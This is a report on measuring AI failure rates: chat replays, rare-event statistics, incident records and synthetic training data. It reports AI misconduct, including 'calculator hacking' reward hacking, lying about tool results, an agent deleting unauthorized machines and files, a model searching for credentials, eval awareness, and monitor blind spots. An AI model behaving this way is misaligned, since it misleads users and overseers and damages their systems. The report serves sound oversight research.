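The user's words, the mix of topics and the earlier replies in each chat are real, though an older model wrote those replies. Nobody reacts to the new reply, but in early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The rating is synthetic, since GPT-5 Thinking graded the final reply in both the replays and the real chats. If that grader consistently misses some failures, the forecast and the measured real rate could agree while both are too low.

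The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from harassment to lying about tool results. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data, so the forecasts may not hold for those groups.

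The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release, they improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before they first looked at the outcomes. They therefore couldn't adjust the GPT-5.4 forecasts to fit the results, but a team deciding whether to release the model would have had only the March version.

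### Large changes and a new kind of failure

For a release decision, it may be enough to know which failures will become more common. When a tracked failure's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Williams and colleagues compared the replays with a set of difficult prompts, which were real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used those prompts in launch decisions, but they cover only nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and extremism. For the 13 large changes in those categories, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%).

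The advantage rests on five cases in which the replay was right and the difficult prompts were wrong. Three of the five involved extremist content. No model had failed any of the difficult prompts on that subject, so the prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as a miss. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, and the replay got all four right while the difficult prompts got two.

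The three misses on extremism do show a weakness of fixed tests. Once every model passes, a test can't show that a newer model is worse. In real use, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The replay also showed an increase, though a much smaller one.

A replay can also uncover a failure that nobody has thought to test for. GPT-5.1 introduced what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as though it had run a search, which could mislead users. The researchers know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT during the period they studied. Their automatic search found calculator hacking in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before the real release.

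This is one success with one fairly common behavior that the researchers already knew about. They say the evidence for the search's sensitivity is limited. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a broader test of a related tool, a monitor that rates the misbehavior of coding agents from 0 to 4. To imitate a new kind of failure, the company removed the description of a known kind from the monitor's instructions and had the monitor rate real examples of that kind again. The monitor still gave 95% of the level 3 cases at least a 2, but gave fewer than half of them a 3. Staff mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4, so they could have missed most of the level 3 cases.

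### No better than assuming nothing changes

Overall, the replays did not beat the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. They scored better on 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but not on average (p = 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the replays about two times in three). The April forecasts had looked somewhat better (p = 0.20) until the researchers noticed that they had entered one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

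Some of the forecasts were very good and others were far off, as these examples show:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
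| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking was the worst case. It tripled, but the replay's forecast was too low by a factor of 21, so a team that trusted it would have believed the problem was nearly solved. Assuming no change would have given an estimate that was too low by a factor of three.

Other summaries of the same study are more encouraging, with OpenAI giving a median error of 1.5-fold and the forecast and real rates having a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts for three releases. But most of that correlation comes from some failures being a hundred times as common as others, which any reasonable forecast will reflect. For the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates alone, the correlation works out at 0.88 for the replays and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing changes.

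The replays did better on large changes, which matter more. They were closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. But a team can't sort the categories this way before release, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change that much. If a replay shows a large increase, the team has to decide whether the model is worse or the replay is wrong.

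The evidence that replays forecast better than difficult prompts is also tentative. When Williams and colleagues converted the prompt results into forecast rates, the replays were more accurate for 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). They don't treat this as a confirmed result because they corrected an error in the calculation after seeing the outcomes. With the March forecasts, the only ones made before release, the p-value was 0.13.

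### An inaccurate replay or outdated conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the old ones took place. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after its release. That gave them three rates for each kind of failure:

- A, when GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations (the forecast)
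- B, when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations
- C, when GPT-5.4 is in real use

B and C have the same model and the same conversations, so any difference beyond chance comes from the replay environment. A and B have the same model and the same environment, so the difference between them comes from using older conversations. The two errors multiply:

A/C = (A/B) · (B/C)

If older conversations doubled a rate and the environment halved it, the forecast would be right by luck. The study found some partial cancellation of this kind, and also that the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the 21-fold error for calculator hacking.

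The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replays with different software from the live product, a problem they say they have since fixed. Protecting privacy may also distort a replay. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI suggests that removing identifying details from chats may have led its grader to flag facts as fabricated when they weren't, and that this may have affected one model more than the other.

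OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a check of the company's revised replay software in which GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior. A replay with the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no calculator hacking. That result would be more reassuring if OpenAI had also shown that the revised software reproduces calculator hacking in a model known to do it, since the earlier version missed about 95% of the cases.

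OpenAI could not report in the card how accurate the GPT-5.5 forecasts had been, because it had changed the software too much to compare them fairly with the real rates. To build a track record, a developer has to keep the old version running until it can score the forecasts made with that version.

If the environment's error is stable, a team can cancel some of it by comparing two replays. OpenAI does this in the GPT-5.6 card by comparing the new model's simulated rates with the old model's. The published GPT-5.4 figures for harassment show how this could improve a forecast. A replay with GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 per 100,000, while that model's real rate was 56.0. A replay with GPT-5.4 gave 36.5. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the simulated change gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6 = 54.4, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the unadjusted 36.5 is. This is the same idea as anchoring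 a survey prediction on a real answer. But the adjustment isn't reliable. Across the nine categories of disallowed content for which both replays have published figures, it helps with four, hurts with four and makes no difference to one. The average error falls only from about 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold.

### How evidence loses its freshness

A log of real chats starts to age as soon as the team collects it. Replaying the chats with a new model updates the final reply, but several other things may have changed:

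- **The users and their requests.** New customers arrive, the season changes, and people bring harder tasks to a model that they know is more capable.
- **The tools.** A model that can now search a user's email has opportunities to fail that it lacked before.
- **The prompts.** Developers revise the standing instructions that a product gives its model, sometimes without changing the model itself.
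- **The earlier replies.** The old model's habits remain in the opening of each chat, and the new model may continue them.

Each of these changes creates a bias that a larger sample from the same period won't remove. The arithmetic is the same as for the shop's calm and angry customers. If the shop's agent fails more often on requests about subscriptions, and a promotion has made those requests more common since the shop collected its log, a replay will understate the failure rate however many old chats it uses.

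Here the shop could correct the estimate if it knew the new share of subscription requests. Often a team knows only that rates drift. Suppose the failure rate moves up or down at random by about d each month, with each month's change independent of the last. After t months, the average squared change is t·d². A sample of n old chats then has

mean squared error = V/n + t·d²

where V is the variance of a single observation, as in the earlier calculation of a simulator's equivalent sample size. Dividing V by this error gives the number of fresh chats that would be equally accurate. For a failure rate of 4% and a typical drift of half a percentage point a month, the results are:

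| Age of the log | 10,000 old chats are worth | 400 old chats are worth |
|---|---|---|
| New | 10,000 fresh chats | 400 fresh chats |
| 1 month | 1,331 | 317 |
| 4 months | 370 | 196 |
| 12 months | 126 | 97 |

After four months, the large log is worth slightly less than 400 chats from this week. A bigger log wouldn't help, because four-month-old chats, however many there are, can't be worth more than V/(t·d²), or 384 fresh ones. Small samples lose value more slowly because most of their error already came from chance. The half-point drift is an invented figure, but a developer that measures its failure rates every week can estimate its own drift.

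Williams and colleagues measured failure rates weekly for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In the categories that varied most, the change of model made the bigger difference. In the median category, however, the failure rate varied more during a single model's time in use than between models, so old data can mislead even when the model is the same.

It's hard to say how much of the weekly variation came from changes in what users asked, because OpenAI also updated the standing instructions and made other adjustments during these periods. Chance also plays a part, since a failure with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear only two or three times in the study's roughly 50,000 weekly GPT-5.1 conversations.

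For the GPT-5.4 forecasts, the researchers used conversations from December 11 to January 31 and measured the outcomes from March 12 to 26, so the conversations were about six to 15 weeks old. They chose a long period to cover more kinds of use and reduce seasonal effects, but now think the most recent conversations might have been better. Their estimate that older conversations caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold comes from a modest change between two similar models, and they warn against applying it to a release that gives a model major new abilities.

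### Agents that depend on the outside world

A chat contains most of what a model needs to write its next reply. But an agent's next step may depend on hundreds of earlier tool calls, and on files and websites that have since changed. A developer usually can't restore all of this, which is one reason OpenAI has a second model simulate the tools.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access. The copy of the code let it run many commands for real, and the original session let it reproduce outages and lost connections. These failures matter because agents often misbehave when tools fail unexpectedly.

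When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with all this help, its rates of misbehavior were close to those in real use. But the original session is least useful when the new model acts very differently from the old one, because the simulator then has to invent more of what happens. Those are also the cases where a team most needs to know what the new model would do.

Results from later releases are fairly encouraging. A replay indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would commit more level 3 misbehavior (actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to) than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company. In one real case, a user had authorized the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, shut down the work running on them and deleted files. Some of the replayed sessions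 came from employees who were already using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast somewhat easier.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor rated 34 of Astra's sessions at 3 or higher, compared with 73 of Sol's, a fall of 53%. With so few cases, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Despite the overall improvement, Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol did.

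In these later tests with simulated tools, a model judge mistook the replay for the original session 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra, down from 49.5% in the original study. The judge was also a newer model, so the simulation may not have become worse. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, but serious misbehavior fell by about the same amount (57%) in tasks where neither model showed such awareness.

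These figures describe OpenAI's own employees, whose work differs from that of most customers. The company treats the figures as evidence about internal risks, not as a direct measure of safety for the public.

### What outsiders can do with public chats

Auditors outside a company can rarely see its users' conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. The users had free access to the models and agreed to the release of their anonymized chats.

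Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. The public chats also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The difference between 1.75 and 2.44 doesn't measure the effect of age alone, because WildChat also has different users. About two-thirds of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. With a 2.44-fold error, an auditor can still distinguish common failures from rare ones, since the rates in their study span four orders of magnitude, but can't tell from the rate alone whether a failure has become 1.5 times as common.

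Old chats can still reveal new failures. When GPT-5.1 replayed WildChat conversations, calculator hacking appeared about as often as in real use, even though the original users had been talking to much older models. An outside auditor with access to GPT-5.1 could therefore have discovered calculator hacking this way.

WildChat was much less useful for agent behavior, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for six such categories were about 37 times as large as for the rest. They also give an average error of 3.6-fold for all eight misalignment categories, which include the same six, so they must have calculated the two figures differently, and a few extreme cases may explain much of the larger one. In any case, short chats from 2023 contain little of the long, tool-based work that people now give to agents.

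Auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error roughly tripled for replies that conceal uncertainty, because a grader that sees only a confident answer can't tell that the model had doubts.

Auditors can use public chats to give the same conversations to models from competing companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 prompts and 15 models from four developers, using an OpenAI model to judge whether each reply was misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

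This agreement is surprising, because Petri is designed to provoke serious misbehavior and most WildChat conversations are mundane. Ordinary chats may reflect general tendencies that also shape behavior in extreme situations. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case neither ranking provides much evidence about behavior in extreme situations. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that their judge might be biased toward OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but both judges could have the same bias.

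OpenAI could calculate how far off WildChat's estimates were because it had the real rates for its own models. An auditor studying another company's model can run the same replay but can't measure the replay's error. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better because its users were talking to earlier OpenAI models. Other developers could help without releasing any conversations. They could replay WildChat themselves and publish the results beside their real failure rates, using a grader that auditors can also run.

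## Rare failures and the limits of deployment records

OpenAI's replays measured failures that occur from about one to a few hundred times per 100,000 replies. Overseers also worry about much rarer failures, such as an agent wiping a company's records. There is a strong case against relying on real-world evidence for these, because a sample of practical size will probably contain none of them, and waiting for one to happen means accepting the harm. Companies' records of real use also omit much of what an overseer needs to know.

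### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system gets through n independent conversations without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

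p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the shop's 400 real conversations had all gone well, the shop could conclude only that its agent fails less than about 0.75% of the time. To conclude that the failure rate is below one in ten million, it would need 30 million conversations without a failure.

| Conversations | Upper bound if all are clean | Chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 1 in 10 million |
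|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 in 133 | 0.004% |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 63% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 95% |

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replaying a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs in one of every ten million. Yet a service that handles a billion conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that events almost impossible to observe in testing can occur in large deployments.

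A system also needs a failure rate far below the limit to be likely to pass such a test. If its true rate is one in 20 million, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30 million conversations without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would need a rate of about one in 285 million.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A widely quoted requirement for airliners allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much testing could justify such a claim about software. They imagined an observer who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate. After t hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of another s hours without one at

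t/(t + s)

The observer should therefore give even odds that the software will last another t hours. Even odds of lasting a billion hours would take a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

An observer who starts out confident needs less testing, but has to justify that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a developer's past successes could justify it. If n earlier products all met their requirements, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the next product has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its requirements. After four trouble-free releases, the chance of a fifth is only 5/6, even if the new product is no more novel than the old ones.

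Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns too. In one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the developer needs another long run without failures after each fix. AI developers who update a model every few weeks have the same difficulty.

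Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and report that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt became whether engineers could trust the test setup and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each result is correct. They add that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about it, and is not a fixed number that they had set, as some readers had assumed.

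Road testing has similar limits. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to support three claims with 95% confidence. For human drivers in the United States, the rates were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| Claim about the cars' failure rate | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
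|---|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% lower than the human rate (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles.

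Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers also need other methods, including simulation, and that some uncertainty will remain when the cars go on sale. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* later argued that waiting for near-perfect cars could itself lead to deaths.

### Why waiting for a catastrophe is unacceptable

The precision of a failure rate depends on how many failures someone has counted. Kalra and Paddock's formula requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths to estimate a death rate to within 20%. If one catastrophe occurs in a year, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from one every 40 years to more than five a year.

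This evidence also arrives too late to inform the decision to release the system. The developer will probably change the system after a catastrophe, so what little the event revealed may not apply to the next version. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems has a similar problem because, as Williams and colleagues point out, the test could cause the harms it was supposed to predict.

Overseers can count milder events instead, just as crashes are easier to count than deaths. This works if the mild and severe events have the same causes, but a refund agent's small arithmetic mistakes are weak evidence of whether it would give a stranger the customer database.

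### Going straight to the rare case

A stress test puts a system in situations where it is more likely to fail. Suppose the shop's agent sometimes refunds the wrong person if the payment service stops responding mid-refund. Such outages affect one conversation in 100,000, and the agent makes the mistake in 1% of them, so the overall rate is one in ten million. The shop would have to watch 30 million ordinary conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. If it simulates an outage in every conversation, it needs only 300 conversations for the same chance.

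Finding the mistake once may be enough, because the shop can then make the agent stop whenever the payment service fails. It doesn't need to know the failure rate to decide that this fix is worthwhile.

Other decisions depend on the rate, which a stress test alone can't provide. Littlewood and Strigini regarded software stress testing as mainly an aid to debugging, because software has no clear equivalent of the load on a bridge. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, add that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to matter, or miss important ones by looking in the wrong place.

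Real records can supply part of the missing evidence. The shop's server logs show how often the payment service goes down, whether or not the agent then makes a mistake. Multiplying that frequency by the 1% failure rate from the stress test gives the overall rate of wrong refunds. A million real conversations would contain about ten outages but probably no wrong refunds of this kind.

Importance sampling extends this idea to many kinds of cases at once. The tester generates dangerous cases more often than they occur in reality, then gives each one less weight:

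estimate = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of tests, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if test i ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. Case xᵢ has probability p(xᵢ) in real use and q(xᵢ) in the test. Suppose the shop runs 10,000 simulated conversations, half of them with an outage. Each conversation with an outage has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. About 50 of these 5,000 end in a wrong refund, so the estimate is 50 × 0.00002/10,000, or one in ten million. The typical chance error is only about 14% of that figure.

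Now suppose the agent also refunds the wrong person in 1% of conversations about accounts shared by two people, and one real conversation in 20,000 is about such an account. The true failure rate is then six in ten million. If the simulator never produces a shared account, the estimate stays near one in ten million however many tests the shop runs, and its sampling error is as small as before. The formula is valid only if the test can produce every kind of case in which real failures occur.

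A simulator that produces such cases very rarely is hardly better. If one simulated conversation in a million involved a shared account, the estimated failure rate would be right on average, but almost every batch of 10,000 tests would miss these failures. In a batch that included one, the estimate would be about 0.5%, thousands of times too high.

### Estimating rare failures in language models

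A language model can give different replies to the same prompt, so one safe reply doesn't show that the next will be safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they sampled one reply to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 replies to each.

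To reduce the number of samples needed, they made an altered version of each model that misbehaves more often, sampled from it, and weighted the replies with the formula above. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. But harmless rewordings of a request sometimes changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate across everything users type.

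In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They used small models and artificial events, such as particular words appearing in the output, whose true probabilities they could establish separately. They warn about under-coverage, in which the altered model rarely produces some of the failures that matter in the original model.

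*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) shows how much damage under-coverage can do. The researchers studied a small model trained to write more secure code, and exaggerated the opposite tendency so that insecure code became common enough to count. Their main method measures how quickly failures become rarer as the exaggeration decreases, then extends that trend back to the real model. With about 1,000 labeled responses per measurement, 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts.

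Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same responses. For one programming task, the model's real failures and the exaggerated ones had no program in common. The importance-sampling estimate was only 1.3% of the direct count, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2%. The trend method was only 31% too high here, but it was about eight times too low on another task, and five times too high for an earlier version of the model on the first task. The researchers could identify the missing failures only because they had already counted real ones directly. An overseer who uses importance sampling to avoid direct counting can't make the same check.

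Other methods avoid building an altered model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but devote more of the sampling to unfinished replies that seem to be heading toward a failure. Another approach searches for prompts that trigger the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this search often finds no such prompts for the rarest failures, so the estimate is zero.

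Jones and colleagues used a small sample of prompts to predict the risk from the worst prompt in a much larger set. They measured how likely each sampled prompt was to produce a harmful answer, fitted a line to the ten highest scores, and extended the line to the larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. They tested the method on sets at most a thousand times larger than the sample and drawn from the same source. The forecasts could fail if real users ask for things the sample didn't include.

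### What deployment records leave out

Once a system has millions of users, an overseer might hope to read its failure rate from incident reports. But the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = amount of use × failure rate × share of failures reported

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, examine this problem in automated driving, where companies have had to report incidents for years. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes. Its data do not adjust for how far each company's cars have driven, some companies have better access to crash information than others, and several reports may describe the same crash. An invented example shows how the first two problems can mislead:

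| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 20 | 5 |
| Miles driven | 10 million | 1 million |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 2 | 5 |
| Share of its crashes that the company reports | 40% | 100% |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 5 | 5 |

The two companies are equally safe. Company B looks safer by the number of reports because its cars drive far less, and more dangerous by the reported rate because it reports all its crashes.

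Comparisons with human drivers can go wrong in the same way. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that human drivers have 382 crashes per 100 million miles but report only 190. A driverless car that was just as safe and recorded every crash would therefore look about twice as dangerous when compared with the reported rate.

California's records on driverless car testing can mislead when people use them for purposes other than compliance. The state required companies testing these cars to report their mileage and each disengagement, when automated driving stops and a person takes over. The state's motor vehicle department says the reports are not meant for comparing companies. Companies choose their own routes and test strategies, and the reports leave out testing on private roads and some testing in other states. A cautious test driver who takes over early may prevent a crash but adds to the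 count, so a lower count doesn't necessarily mean a safer car. California has since expanded its reporting rules, which complicates comparisons between years.

Studies that include mileage are better. Lin and colleagues discuss one that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles in Waymo's driverless cars with estimates for human drivers. That distance is nearly twice the minimum that Kalra and Paddock calculated for injuries, but about one-fortieth of the minimum for deaths. The comparison also depends on matching the human estimates to the kinds of roads and places where Waymo's cars drove. Waymo has the most detailed data and an interest in the result, so outsiders need to see how the researchers did the matching.

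Lin and colleagues do not estimate any safety rates. They show why these records can't support a ranking without further information, but not how wrong any particular ranking is. They recommend deciding before launch what the records must show, because a company that didn't record the amount of use at the time may be unable to reconstruct it.

Records of AI services have the same gaps, and some AI failures are harder to notice than a car crash. A patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice to rest in a dark room may never learn that it was wrong. People who do notice a failure may stop using the service. Suppose the shop's agent fails 12% of customers with complicated orders, who make up a fifth of all customers, and 2% of everyone else. Its overall failure rate is 4%. If three-quarters of the customers with complicated orders give up and telephone instead, the rate among those who remain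 falls to 2.6%, which meets the shop's 3% limit even though the agent has not improved.

These gaps matter less when the overseer only wants to know whether a failure is possible. One well-documented incident can show that it is, even if nobody knows how many similar ones went unreported. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that the failure doesn't happen.

### When synthetic evidence is the better purchase

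Suppose the shop thinks there is a 50% chance that its agent has the outage fault, which would cause one wrong refund in ten million conversations. It can observe a million real conversations or run 300 simulated ones with an outage. If the test it chooses produces no wrong refunds, the chance of the fault falls to only 47.5% with the real conversations but to about 5% with the simulated ones, provided a simulated outage triggers the fault as often as a real one.

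The shop may doubt that its simulated outages are realistic enough. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that they trigger the fault as often as real outages do, and a 50% chance that they can't trigger it at all. A clean result would then lower the chance of the fault to 34%, so the test would still be much more informative than a million real conversations. It would be worth paying for if the result could change what the shop does.

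Synthetic evidence is the better choice when a failure is too rare to appear in any real sample the team can collect, but the team can reproduce a likely cause. The case is stronger if a real failure would seriously harm someone, or if finding the failure once would be enough to justify a safeguard. If the decision depends on the failure rate, the team also needs real records of how often the cause arises.

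If nobody has thought of outages, the simulated conversations won't include them and can't reveal the fault. A million real conversations probably wouldn't reveal it either. The shop can still limit the damage, whatever the cause, by capping the refunds the agent can make without human approval.

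## Synthetic data for training models and monitors

Besides capping refunds, the shop can train a monitor, a classifier that reads conversations as they happen and flags suspicious ones. The monitor needs examples of fraud to learn from. The shop has few real ones, so it asks a language model to write thousands.

Errors in training data do more lasting damage than errors in test data. A flawed test misleads overseers about a system but doesn't change it, and they can run a better test later. Training on flawed data builds the errors into the system, and a test won't reveal them if its cases come from the same generator as the training data.

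Suppose 60% of real fraud attempts are blunt demands and 40% are slow deceptions over many messages, but the generator writes only blunt demands. After training, the monitor catches 95% of the blunt attempts and 20% of the slow ones, which is 65% of real fraud. On a test written by the same generator, it catches 95%. More examples from that generator might help the monitor catch slightly more blunt attempts, but they would not help it catch slow ones.

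Labels can hide errors in the same way. Suppose a model judge mislabels 10% of conversations and the monitor learns to copy its labels exactly. The monitor is right 90% of the time, but it scores 100% on a test that uses the same judge's labels. If the monitor and the test labels are each wrong in a share e of cases, and both are wrong in a share c, then

measured accuracy = 1 − 2(e − c)

If a monitor and its test labels each get 10% of yes-or-no cases wrong, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases. The monitor's measured accuracy is then 82%, below its true accuracy of 90%. At equal error rates, measured accuracy is too high whenever the monitor and the labels share more than half of their errors.

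### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Errors can also build up over time if developers train each new model on the output of the last one. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. A bell curve is enough to show how it works:

1. Take 100 real measurements and fit a bell curve to them by calculating their mean and variance.
2. Discard the measurements and draw 100 new ones from the curve.
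3. Fit a new curve to those, and repeat.

The standard maximum-likelihood fit sets the variance to the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. On average, this slightly underestimates the true variance, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1% in each generation. After 100 generations, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

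The median run ends below this average, at about 13%, because a few runs with a large variance pull the average up. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 stops the average from shrinking, but the median still falls to about 36%. This happens because random errors multiply from one generation to the next, so a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves a loss of 1%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds more generally that biased estimation speeds up collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the final state, in which the variance is zero and the curve has shrunk to a single point.

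Rare cases disappear first. In the original curve, about one value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the center. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, fewer than one in a million lies that far from the center, even if the center has not moved. A developer who trained a monitor on such data would leave out the unusual cases that the monitor is supposed to catch.

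### How much real data prevents collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024, when they reported that AI models collapse after repeated training on generated data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this depends on discarding the old data. When they kept the real data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse.

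The bell curve behaves in the same way:

| What each new curve is fitted to | Expected variance after 100 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 samples from the last curve | 37% | 0% |
| 99 samples from the last curve and 1 new real one | 68% | 66% |
| 90 samples from the last curve and 10 new real ones | 95% | 95% |
| The original 100 real samples and all later generated ones | 98% | 98% |

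Later work also finds that a little real data makes a large difference. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that a bell curve must collapse if generated data completely replace real data, and adds that even 1% real data changes the outcome. But when accumulating data prevents collapse, the resulting model can still be worse than one trained on the real data alone, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025). Some researchers cited in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* argue that accumulation only delays collapse, and that each round may need fresh real data.

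There is no single right proportion of real to synthetic data. For certain regression models that receive new real data in every round of training, *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) shows that the best weight on the real data is always at least one half. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, derive a minimum rate of human data for models that choose among discrete options, as language models choose among words. They note that an earlier minimum can become meaningless when there are very many options.

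The quality of the generator matters too. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, trained image classifiers on pictures from an older generator. Replacing 10% of the pictures with real photographs helped a lot, and with 30% to 40% real photographs the classifiers did about as well as those trained only on real ones. Classifiers trained only on pictures from a better generator came close to that performance.

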